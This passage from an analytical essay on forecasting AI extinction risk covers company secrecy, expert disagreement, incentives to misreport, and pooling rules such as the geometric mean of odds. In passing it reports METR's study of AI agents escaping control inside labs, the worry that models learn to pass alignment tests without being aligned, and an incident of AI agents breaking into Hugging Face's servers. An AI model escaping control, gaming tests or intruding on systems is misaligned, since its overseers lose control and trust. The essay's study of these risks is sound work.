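In principle, the public could learn from METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence, just as Tom learns from Mei's estimate. Readers would need to know roughly what METR believed beforehand and trust that it reports its views freely. Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review. But a reader who sees only the reviews that companies allow can't tell how many unfavourable ones they would have blocked.

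METR had much better access for an assessment, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its highest-level conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. The public therefore couldn't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

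METR's access did not produce certainty either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. In its companion review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations had both seen extensive private data and agreed on the level of risk, but still differed on whether a warning was due.

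Secrecy doesn't always matter this much. METR examined how AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The two assessments covered different subjects, so they can't show whether companies became more secretive during the year.

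Publishing all the evidence would help, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgements, and points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If a company publishes a model's good results on an alignment test, for example, readers may still be unable to tell whether the model is well behaved or has merely learned to pass such tests, so people with different priors will interpret the results differently.

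### How much of each gap knowledge could explain

Evidence multiplies odds, so the simplest way to compare a gap with the effect of knowledge is to divide one odds ratio by the other. In the table, the effect of prior thought is the ratio between the odds given by ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about AI's effects and the odds given by those who had thought little. The effect of debate is the factor by which debate narrowed the gap.

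| Gap | Ratio of odds | Possible effect of knowledge | Ratio left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers educated in Asia; in Europe or North America | 2.1 | 1.9 (prior thought) | 1.1 |
| Safety leaders; AI researchers | 6.3 | 1.9 (prior thought) | 3.4 |
| XPT AI experts; superforecasters | 13 | 1.6 (debate) | 8 |
| Concerned; sceptical forecasters in the FRI project | 333 | 1.6 (debate) | 208 |

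The first row is an upper limit, and the true figure is almost certainly lower. Prior thought could explain most of the regional gap only if nearly everyone educated in Asia had thought a lot about AI's effects, hardly anyone educated elsewhere had, and thinking about the subject raised their estimates. It could still explain a smaller part of the gap. On ESPAI's question about outcomes, respondents educated in Asia had the same medians for the best and worst outcomes as respondents who had thought more about AI's effects. Anyone with the anonymised 2023 data could check whether researchers educated in Asia had thought more about the subject, and whether the regional gap disappears among people who had thought about it equally.

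Knowledge probably explains a larger part of the gap between safety leaders and AI researchers, but not most of it. Even if learning caused the whole ESPAI difference, a factor of 1.9, it would take nearly three such steps to get from 5% to 25%. Safety leaders know much more about the arguments than a typical researcher who has thought "a lot" about AI's effects, so the effect of their knowledge could be larger than 1.9. But some of the 1.9 must come from worried people choosing to think about the subject.

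The gap between experts and superforecasters is the hardest to explain by differences in knowledge, because the two groups spent weeks or months sharing what they knew. At the rate their estimates converged in the FRI project, closing the gap would take about eleven more rounds of the same length, and people usually learn less each time an argument is repeated. Different priors better explain most of the gap.

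Median estimates show no gap between universities and industry in general, so there is no difference for knowledge to explain. The American public's estimates are harder to explain by knowledge, because they are higher than AI researchers' even though the public presumably knows less about AI. Grace and Young's participants gave a mean of 24% and a median of 11% before they read any argument, compared with 16.2% and 5% for researchers on ESPAI's similar question. If people gave low estimates mainly because they didn't know the arguments, the public's estimates should be lower than the researchers'.

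Nobody has measured how frontier companies' private knowledge affects estimates of AI risk. METR could do so by asking its reviewers for a probability before and after they read a company's confidential material.

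## Whether money, careers and national interest shift estimates

People at frontier AI companies can see evidence that outsiders can't, but many of them own shares in the business whose risks they are judging. Critics suspect them of giving estimates that suit their employer, and safety organisations, academics and governments face similar suspicions.

A forecaster's interests may match their estimate of AI risk for three reasons. They may misreport their belief, telling a survey 5% when they privately think the risk is 20%. They may come to sincerely believe the 5% because it suits them, perhaps by reading worrying arguments more critically than reassuring ones. Or they may have chosen a job that fits a belief they already held, as many safety researchers probably did.

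An anonymous survey can reveal a belief that someone has been hiding, but it can't correct for self-interest that has shaped a sincere belief, because the person would give the same estimate anonymously or publicly.

### Reasons to go high and reasons to go low

Almost every group has something to gain from a high estimate and something to gain from a low one.

| Group | Reasons to give a low estimate | Reasons to give a high estimate |
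|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Avoiding regulation; protecting the value of their shares | Advertising a powerful product; bringing in rules that burden rivals |
| Safety organisations | Seeming moderate enough to influence companies | Attracting donations and attention |
| Academics | Avoiding a reputation as a crackpot; keeping attention on harms they study | Winning grants for safety research |
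| Governments | Protecting an industry they want to lead the world | Justifying export controls and more power over companies |

A theory that can explain any estimate is no use until someone specifies which motive should dominate, and when.

The charge that companies play risk down rests mainly on their lobbying. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator who accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta couldn't say how big the risk is at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. But lobbyists and policy staff speak for the company, so their caution is poor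 evidence of what its researchers believe. A person might also decline to give a p(doom) because they consider any such number a wild guess.

The opposite charge is that warnings about extinction are a form of marketing, or a way to get governments to restrain competitors. The best example is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei argued for a global slowdown in AI development, but also for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Those restrictions would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals. On the other hand, the Associated Press reported two days later that AI stocks had plunged after calls to slow the industry, which is not what a successful advertisement does. (Anthropic and OpenAI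 weren't yet publicly traded, so share prices don't show what investors thought the calls did for those two companies.)

Safety organisations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and an organisation that concluded AI was safe would have little reason to exist. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain why their estimates are so high. A 1% chance of human extinction would already justify far more work than the field does, so its leaders gain little financially by saying 25% instead of 5%. Many safety researchers could also earn more at the companies they criticise. People who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to join these organisations, which explains the higher estimates at least as well as money does.

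Academics may underreport their concern in public because speculation can damage their reputations. Those who study present harms such as bias also have a professional reason to resent attention to distant ones. A direct test would compare academics' anonymised survey answers with the same people's published remarks. If they are hiding their concern, the survey answers should show more of it.

### The July statement and the September warnings

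In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatories. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

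The statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that company staff simply play risk down. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that about a third of the signatories (394) worked at OpenAI. But the statement contains no probability. A person who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 60% could both want such an option, so the signatures can't be converted into an estimate. They also don't show what share of staff agree, because the statement doesn't give the number of people who could have signed.

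Signing may also have helped some people's careers. An Anthropic employee who signed was joining the chief executive and several co-founders rather than defying them. And because the request covered everyone, no company would have to slow down alone. Sincere people caught in a race would ask for that, but so would a company that wanted its rivals to stop too. The steps companies take without waiting for the others are more informative. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, which burdens Anthropic without binding its competitors.

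The September warnings, which included numbers, began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Coxon argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence of accuracy. It also doesn't rule out other rewards, such as attention, since Coxon's post drew 150 million views.

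Coxon's charge was also more limited than many summaries suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but not fake. He thought that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. On this account, incentives change people's actions more than their beliefs about the risk.

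Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the next day while still working there. The table lists the views Hubinger and others expressed in September and October.

| Person | Position at the time | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly Anthropic and OpenAI | "More likely than not" that humanity loses control on the current path, possibly ending in extinction |
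| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | About one in three that AI takes over human civilisation |
| Paul Christiano | Formerly head of safety at a US government AI centre | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon |

*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes Coxon, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano. The table doesn't support the conclusion that people give higher numbers once they are free of an employer. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade, while Coxon and Turner estimated the chance of a loss of control, which people might survive. Hubinger's figure is arguably the most alarming given its time frame, and it is at least twice ESPAI's median for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline.

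Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. This would be an odd way to advertise the company and would make more sense as an attempt to win support for regulation, but the simplest explanation is that Hubinger believes it.

Constantin also reports a claim by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, that the more senior AI developers are, the more concerned they tend to be. Senior staff usually own more shares, so if money mainly made people complacent, they should be less concerned. But senior staff also see more confidential evidence, and many of those at Anthropic joined early because they were worried. Marks's claim is an impression, which a company could quickly check with an anonymous poll.

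### What Chinese officials and media said

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, some Western outlets reported that China had rejected the warnings as a Cold War ploy. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* asked in its headline why China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Its text merged two separate remarks, attributing to Beijing the view that the calls were "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook".

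The first expression came from the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun. Asked about Amodei's essay, Guo replied that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo also said all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI". Castillo and Chan quote "Cold War playbook" from an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The editorial was about Amodei's September essay. Neither remark was about the employees' July statement, which doesn't mention China.

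The editorial objected to "containment provisions targeting China", which the essay did contain. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei wanted Washington to withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of foreign data centres. A Chinese official could think extinction quite likely and still oppose those measures. Castillo and Chan also mention a recent article in which the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, so the government doesn't treat every warning about AI as propaganda.

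Not all Chinese media took the Global Times line either. *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, Gao's (高) article for the financial site Wallstreetcn, reported the New York testimony without dismissing it and put Turner's one-in-three estimate in the headline.

None of this coverage includes a probability from a Chinese official or researcher. Government positions are a poor substitute because they reflect trade, security and diplomacy as well as beliefs about AI. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not say how likely they thought extinction was, and two signatories can't represent a country's researchers.

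The same caution applies to the United States. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. His argument is about what America would lose by stopping, not the chance of disaster. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% and still agree with Bessent if they thought a Chinese lead would be more dangerous. National interest clearly affects what both governments say, but no survey has measured how it affects their citizens' private estimates.

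### The OpenAI dismissals

If employees can lose their jobs for speaking openly about risk, the estimates they give in public may be too low. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026 is the most prominent recent case, and the two sides disagree about what it shows.

The dismissals became public on 1 October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

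OpenAI told the reporter Emily Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It has not published the details of the alleged violations. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) has the fullest account of the dispute. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

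Korbak recalled being told verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say she had used the account for recruiting, with permission, and had asked IT to remove her access. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time.

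Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which side is right, but the effect on other employees' candour depends on what those employees believe happened. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, even a justified dismissal could make staff more guarded, especially when the company doesn't explain what is allowed.

The case is weaker evidence about risk estimates in particular. Nobody claims that OpenAI fired anyone for stating a high p(doom). A month earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Employees of these companies seem fairly free to say they are frightened, but may run a greater risk if they share the confidential details that would let others judge whether that fear is justified.

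Such worries predate this dispute. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

### Evidence from other fields

Nobody has run a good experiment on whether employers shift estimates of AI risk, but researchers have studied similar questions in medicine, law and finance.

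The largest known association between industry links and research conclusions comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for factors such as the quality of the review, the odds of that conclusion were almost 90 times as high for authors with industry links. The typical association in drug research is far smaller. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were about 1.3 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions.

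Neither comparison can show whether experts were influenced or were chosen for their existing views, because a tobacco company could hire scientists who already doubted the danger. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) ruled out that kind of selection in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and randomly led them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who believed they worked for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. The difference reached about 0.85 standard deviations on a scale that requires a lot of judgement, and was smaller on one that mostly involves counting facts.

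This is the most relevant result for AI, because it concerns experts judging risk, and estimating the chance of extinction involves more judgement than scoring either scale. On ESPAI's extinction question, 0.85 standard deviations would be about 20 percentage points, roughly the gap between the mean estimates of safety leaders and AI researchers. An employer effect of that size could in principle explain the gap. But the forensic experts worked in an adversarial system, where each side expects its expert to help, and a survey of AI researchers has no such sides.

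Two studies of finance show how to tell misreporting from sincere belief. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tones?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) compared what stock analysts told different audiences. Analysts whose banks had business with a company tended to recommend its shares more warmly, which influenced small investors. Their earnings forecasts, which large investors watched more closely, were not correspondingly optimistic, which suggests they distorted the recommendations deliberately. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at the home purchases of 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation. If they had secretly expected a crash, they would probably have sold their houses or avoided buying. They did no better than lawyers or analysts in other fields, so most of them probably believed what their industry was telling its customers.

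Similar evidence for AI would come from private decisions, such as whether staff save for retirement or keep their shares. These decisions are only rough guides, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone may still save in case it doesn't.

### Why correct forecasts of extinction can't earn a reward

Paying people for accuracy is the usual remedy for both careless and dishonest forecasts. It fails for extinction, because the forecaster can't enjoy the reward for being right. Suppose someone believes that the chance of extinction is *q* and reports *p*, under the squared penalty described earlier. Let *w* stand for how much the forecaster cares about a penalty after extinction, relative to one in a surviving world. Then

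**expected penalty = *q* × *w* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*²**

A forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by reporting *p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability they believe and *w* is the weight they give to the penalty if the event happens. For an ordinary event, *w* is 1 and the best report is *q*. For extinction, *w* is 0 and the best report is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. Even a forecaster who cared a tenth as much about the penalty after extinction would do best to report 1.1% if they believed the risk was 10%.

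A bet can avoid part of the problem by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. But the bet is also a loan, which makes it difficult to infer a probability from it. For someone who could otherwise borrow at 3% above inflation, the terms make financial sense only if they think the world has at least a 27% chance of ending by 2030. If their borrowing rate were 5% above inflation, a chance of about 6% would be enough.

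The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed the method in 2021. They reasoned that if both groups are informed and trying hard, the best way to predict the other group's answer is to work out the right answer oneself. In their tests on questions that resolved, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy.

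The reasoning fails for people who think they know something the others don't. A company researcher who believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other group to say 3%, should predict 3%. The XPT asked participants separately for their own beliefs, so they didn't have to hide them, but the payments gave them no direct reason to state those beliefs honestly.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does reward people's own answers. Everyone answers a question and also predicts how common each answer will be. The main part of the score for an answer is

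**ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ typical predicted share)**

where the typical share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People can earn further points for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose the question is whether the extinction risk is at least 10%, and respondents typically predict that 25% of their colleagues will say yes and 75% no. If 40% in fact say yes, that answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. An answer does well if it is more common than people expected.

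This rewards honesty because people treat their own view as a clue to what others think. Someone who is privately worried has reason to think worry is more common than the group predicts, so they should expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group and a common prior, and the second assumption is doubtful for AI risk.

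Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on more than 2,000 psychologists for a 2012 study of questionable research practices. They told one group that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The method may therefore reveal some beliefs that people would rather hide, but a small payment wouldn't persuade anyone who feared losing a job. No such method can detect self-deception, because a person who sincerely believes a convenient estimate is already answering honestly.

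### How to identify an incentive effect

An AI company could measure misreporting by asking a random half of its staff for a signed estimate of extinction risk from AI and the other half for an anonymous one. The difference between the halves would show how much people adjust their answers when they can be identified. The company would need about 390 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share who put the risk at 10% or more. An outside organisation should run the survey, because employees who doubted their anonymity would still give guarded answers.

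Anonymous estimates from the same people before and after they change jobs can show whether employers change people's views or attract people who already hold them. But a change in views could come from the new employer's incentives or from what people learn there, including confidential test results.

Share vesting dates could help separate the effect of money on estimates from the effect of knowledge. Researchers usually learn little about AI risk in the week their shares vest, but they become free to leave without losing those shares. If anonymous estimates rise just after vesting, money was probably holding them down. If only signed estimates rise, that would suggest people had been understating the risk publicly. Both comparisons should include everyone who resigns, since their estimates may have changed most.

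## How to combine estimates from groups that disagree

Even after a survey's organisers have removed every distorting incentive they could find, one group may still say 5% and another 10%. To get a single figure, the organisers need a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of region. On ESPAI's undated extinction question, reporting the mean instead of the median more than triples the answer, from 5% to 16.2%. Using the median for researchers educated in Asia instead of the median for those educated in Europe or North America only doubles it.

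### Five pooling rules

The most familiar rule is the arithmetic mean. For *n* forecasts,

**arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n**

The median is the middle answer. A trimmed mean discards the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. The geometric mean of odds multiplies instead of adding. Each probability is first converted into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p), and then

**pooled odds O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)**

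Converting back gives a pooled probability of O ÷ (1 + O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds leads to the same result.

Extremizing is an extra step that makes a pooled forecast more confident by raising its odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

**extremized odds = O^a**

If *a* is 1.5, a pooled forecast of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 3.6% (1 to 27), and one of 90% becomes 96.4%.

The table applies these rules to the nine answers used earlier to compare means and medians: 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The trimmed mean drops one answer from each end.

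| Rule | Original answers | 0% becomes 0.1% | 0% becomes 0.1% and 60% becomes 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.9% | 15.9% | 20.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| The same, extremized (*a* = 1.5) | 0% | 1.6% | 6.4% |

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0%, whatever the other eight people say. Analysts therefore have to change or drop such answers, and the result depends on how they do it. Replacing the zero with 0.1% gives 5.9%, replacing it with one in a million gives 2.8%, and dropping it gives 9.6%. In the XPT, seven of 163 participants put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

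The arithmetic mean hardly changes when someone raises their estimate from 0% to 0.1%, but it is sensitive to high answers. The median and trimmed mean stay the same under both changes in the table. This helps if extreme answers come from people who misread the question, but it loses useful information if they come from the people who know most.

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds also suit different situations. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it a one in a trillion chance. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about one in a million. If one engineer has made a serious mistake and nobody can tell which, 25% is the right answer and the bridge should close. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean when someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't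 know whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is then 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when everyone is weighing the same evidence and their errors tend to multiply or divide the odds. It also gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence, as long as they agree on how much that evidence changes the odds. For example, if two people say 1% and 20%, then see a test result that both think doubles the odds, the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 19.0% if they pool first and 17.7% if they update first.

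### Shared and separate evidence

The right combined forecast can be higher than every individual forecast, and no kind of average can produce it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with two experts predicting whether a coin will land heads. At first they know only that its chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If both see the same test flip land heads, each should say two-thirds, and their average is correct. If they see different flips and both land heads, each should still say two-thirds, but someone who knew about both flips would say three-quarters. Extremizing the average by raising its odds to the power of about 1.6 gives three-quarters.

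How much to extremize therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while an average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one common model of forecasting, that making the pooled forecast slightly more confident is more likely to help than to hurt. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), a pooled forecast may even need to become less confident when forecasters share much of their information.

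XPT participants spent months reading one another's arguments, so their final forecasts probably need little extremizing. ESPAI respondents answer alone, but many have read the same papers.

Extremizing is especially risky for rare events, because the usual formula moves forecasts away from 50%. That is appropriate for the coin, which both experts initially thought had a 50% chance of landing heads. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that a pooling method should take account of the probability people would give before seeing any private evidence. One way to do this is

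**log pooled odds = log starting odds + a × (average log odds − log starting odds)**

Suppose a panel's geometric mean of odds gives 5.8% and *a* is 1.5. The extremized estimate is 1.5% if the members' shared starting point was 50%, and 13% if it was 1%. Nobody knows what starting point AI researchers share for human extinction, or whether they share one, so even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain.

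### Which rules have forecast best

Pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than individual ones because some of the individual errors cancel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median XPT forecast on short-run questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a rule predicting no change, but it was not more accurate than a rule that continued the current trend.

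The geometric mean of odds has done well in two large comparisons. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested several rules for combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 people. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version, which raises the combined odds to a power, did better still. The best exponent was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9.

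The other comparison covers about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average squared penalty, where lower is better, was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduced these penalties to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, so weighting mattered more than the choice of rule. Extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 made little difference to the squared penalty but did worse on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

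This evidence comes from questions that resolved, usually within a few years. Many forecasts on such questions are far from 0% and 100%, and in that range the rules give similar results. Estimates of extinction risk vary far more. Among XPT participants who gave AI a chance above zero of causing extinction by 2100, one in twenty put the chance at about one in a million or lower, and one in twenty put it at about 37% or higher. Converted into an annual risk, the arithmetic mean of their estimates was 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%, so the highest result was about 22 times the lowest. The choice of rule therefore matters most for questions like extinction risk, on which nobody has been able to test the rules.

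Pooling also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If nearly all AI researchers overestimate a risk because of the same mistaken assumption, surveying ten times as many won't correct the overestimate. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other settings, but they leave open how informative ESPAI's averages are.

### Weights from calibration questions

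Another approach is to give better forecasters more weight. The best-known method is Cooke's classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988. Experts answer the questions of interest and calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

An expert's statistical accuracy depends on how often the true values fall in each interval. They should fall below the expert's 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, and so on. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) gives a simplified example with ten questions. An expert whose 90% ranges are reliable should miss about one of the ten true values, with a 7% chance of missing at least three and a 0.2% chance of missing at least five. The statistical accuracy score is a similar probability,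 so an expert who misses many values gets a very low score.

The method also rewards narrow ranges, through an information score:

**weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information**

Experts who score below a cut-off for statistical accuracy get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions can leave only a few with any influence on the result. Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated the damage caused by invasive species in the Great Lakes. After 13 calibration questions, one expert received 65% of the weight and another received the remaining 35%. Weighting all nine equally produced similar median estimates, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

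Colson and Cooke also reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Only 87 of about 320 experts had a statistical accuracy score above 0.05, so most were demonstrably bad at expressing their uncertainty. Reputation can't replace testing, because in the research Colson and Cooke review, peers' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance.

Performance weights seem to improve forecasts, although early evidence overstated the improvement. They beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 older studies in one review, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the reviewers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. A fairer test sets the weights with some calibration questions and checks them on the others. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights did better on this test in 26 of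 the 33 newer studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that combining experts' full distributions improved predictions over a plain average of their medians, by 58% with performance weights and by 29% with equal weights.

Critics doubt that a short test can identify the best experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements, while most of the 33 newer studies used ten questions. A test is even less informative when its questions are related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines a study of political violence whose 21 questions contained only about as much information as 11 independent ones. The standard method gave one expert 98% of the weight, and correcting for the overlap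 reduced this to 85%. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

Calibration questions about AI would probably overlap in this way, as the XPT's four questions about AI progress did.

Even a perfect calibration test might not identify who is right about extinction. Colson and Cooke explain that researchers almost never observe the outcomes they most want to predict, having done so in only two of the 45 older studies and none of the 33 newer ones. So even the fairer test only compares performance on some calibration questions with performance on others. Colson and Cooke also warn that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as AI risk does.

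Weighting forecasters by other measures of skill could raise the pooled estimate, lower it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on the measure. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so weighting by it would change little. Weighting by skill at predicting other people's forecasts would lower the pooled estimate. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Weighting by performance in a forecasting contest could raise the estimate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results noted that some of the strongest performers in a 2023 contest, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

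### Representing people or finding the truth

Pollsters use weights for a different reason, to make a sample resemble a population. Post-stratification divides respondents into groups and weights each group's average by its share of the population:

**population estimate = sum over groups of (population share × group average)**

Suppose 80 Western-educated members of a panel estimate the risk at 5% and 20 Asian-educated members estimate it at 10%. If 40% of all AI researchers studied in Asia, post-stratification gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%. Each Asian-educated member then counts as two people and each Western-educated member as three-quarters of one. Unequal weights make the result less precise, so these 100 people provide about as much information as 80 equally weighted ones.

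Weighting estimates by population can give too much influence to a few people when their group is small. The Delphi panel of 272 experts described earlier included two from Africa. If its organisers weighted it to match the world's population, those two would have nearly a fifth of the total weight.

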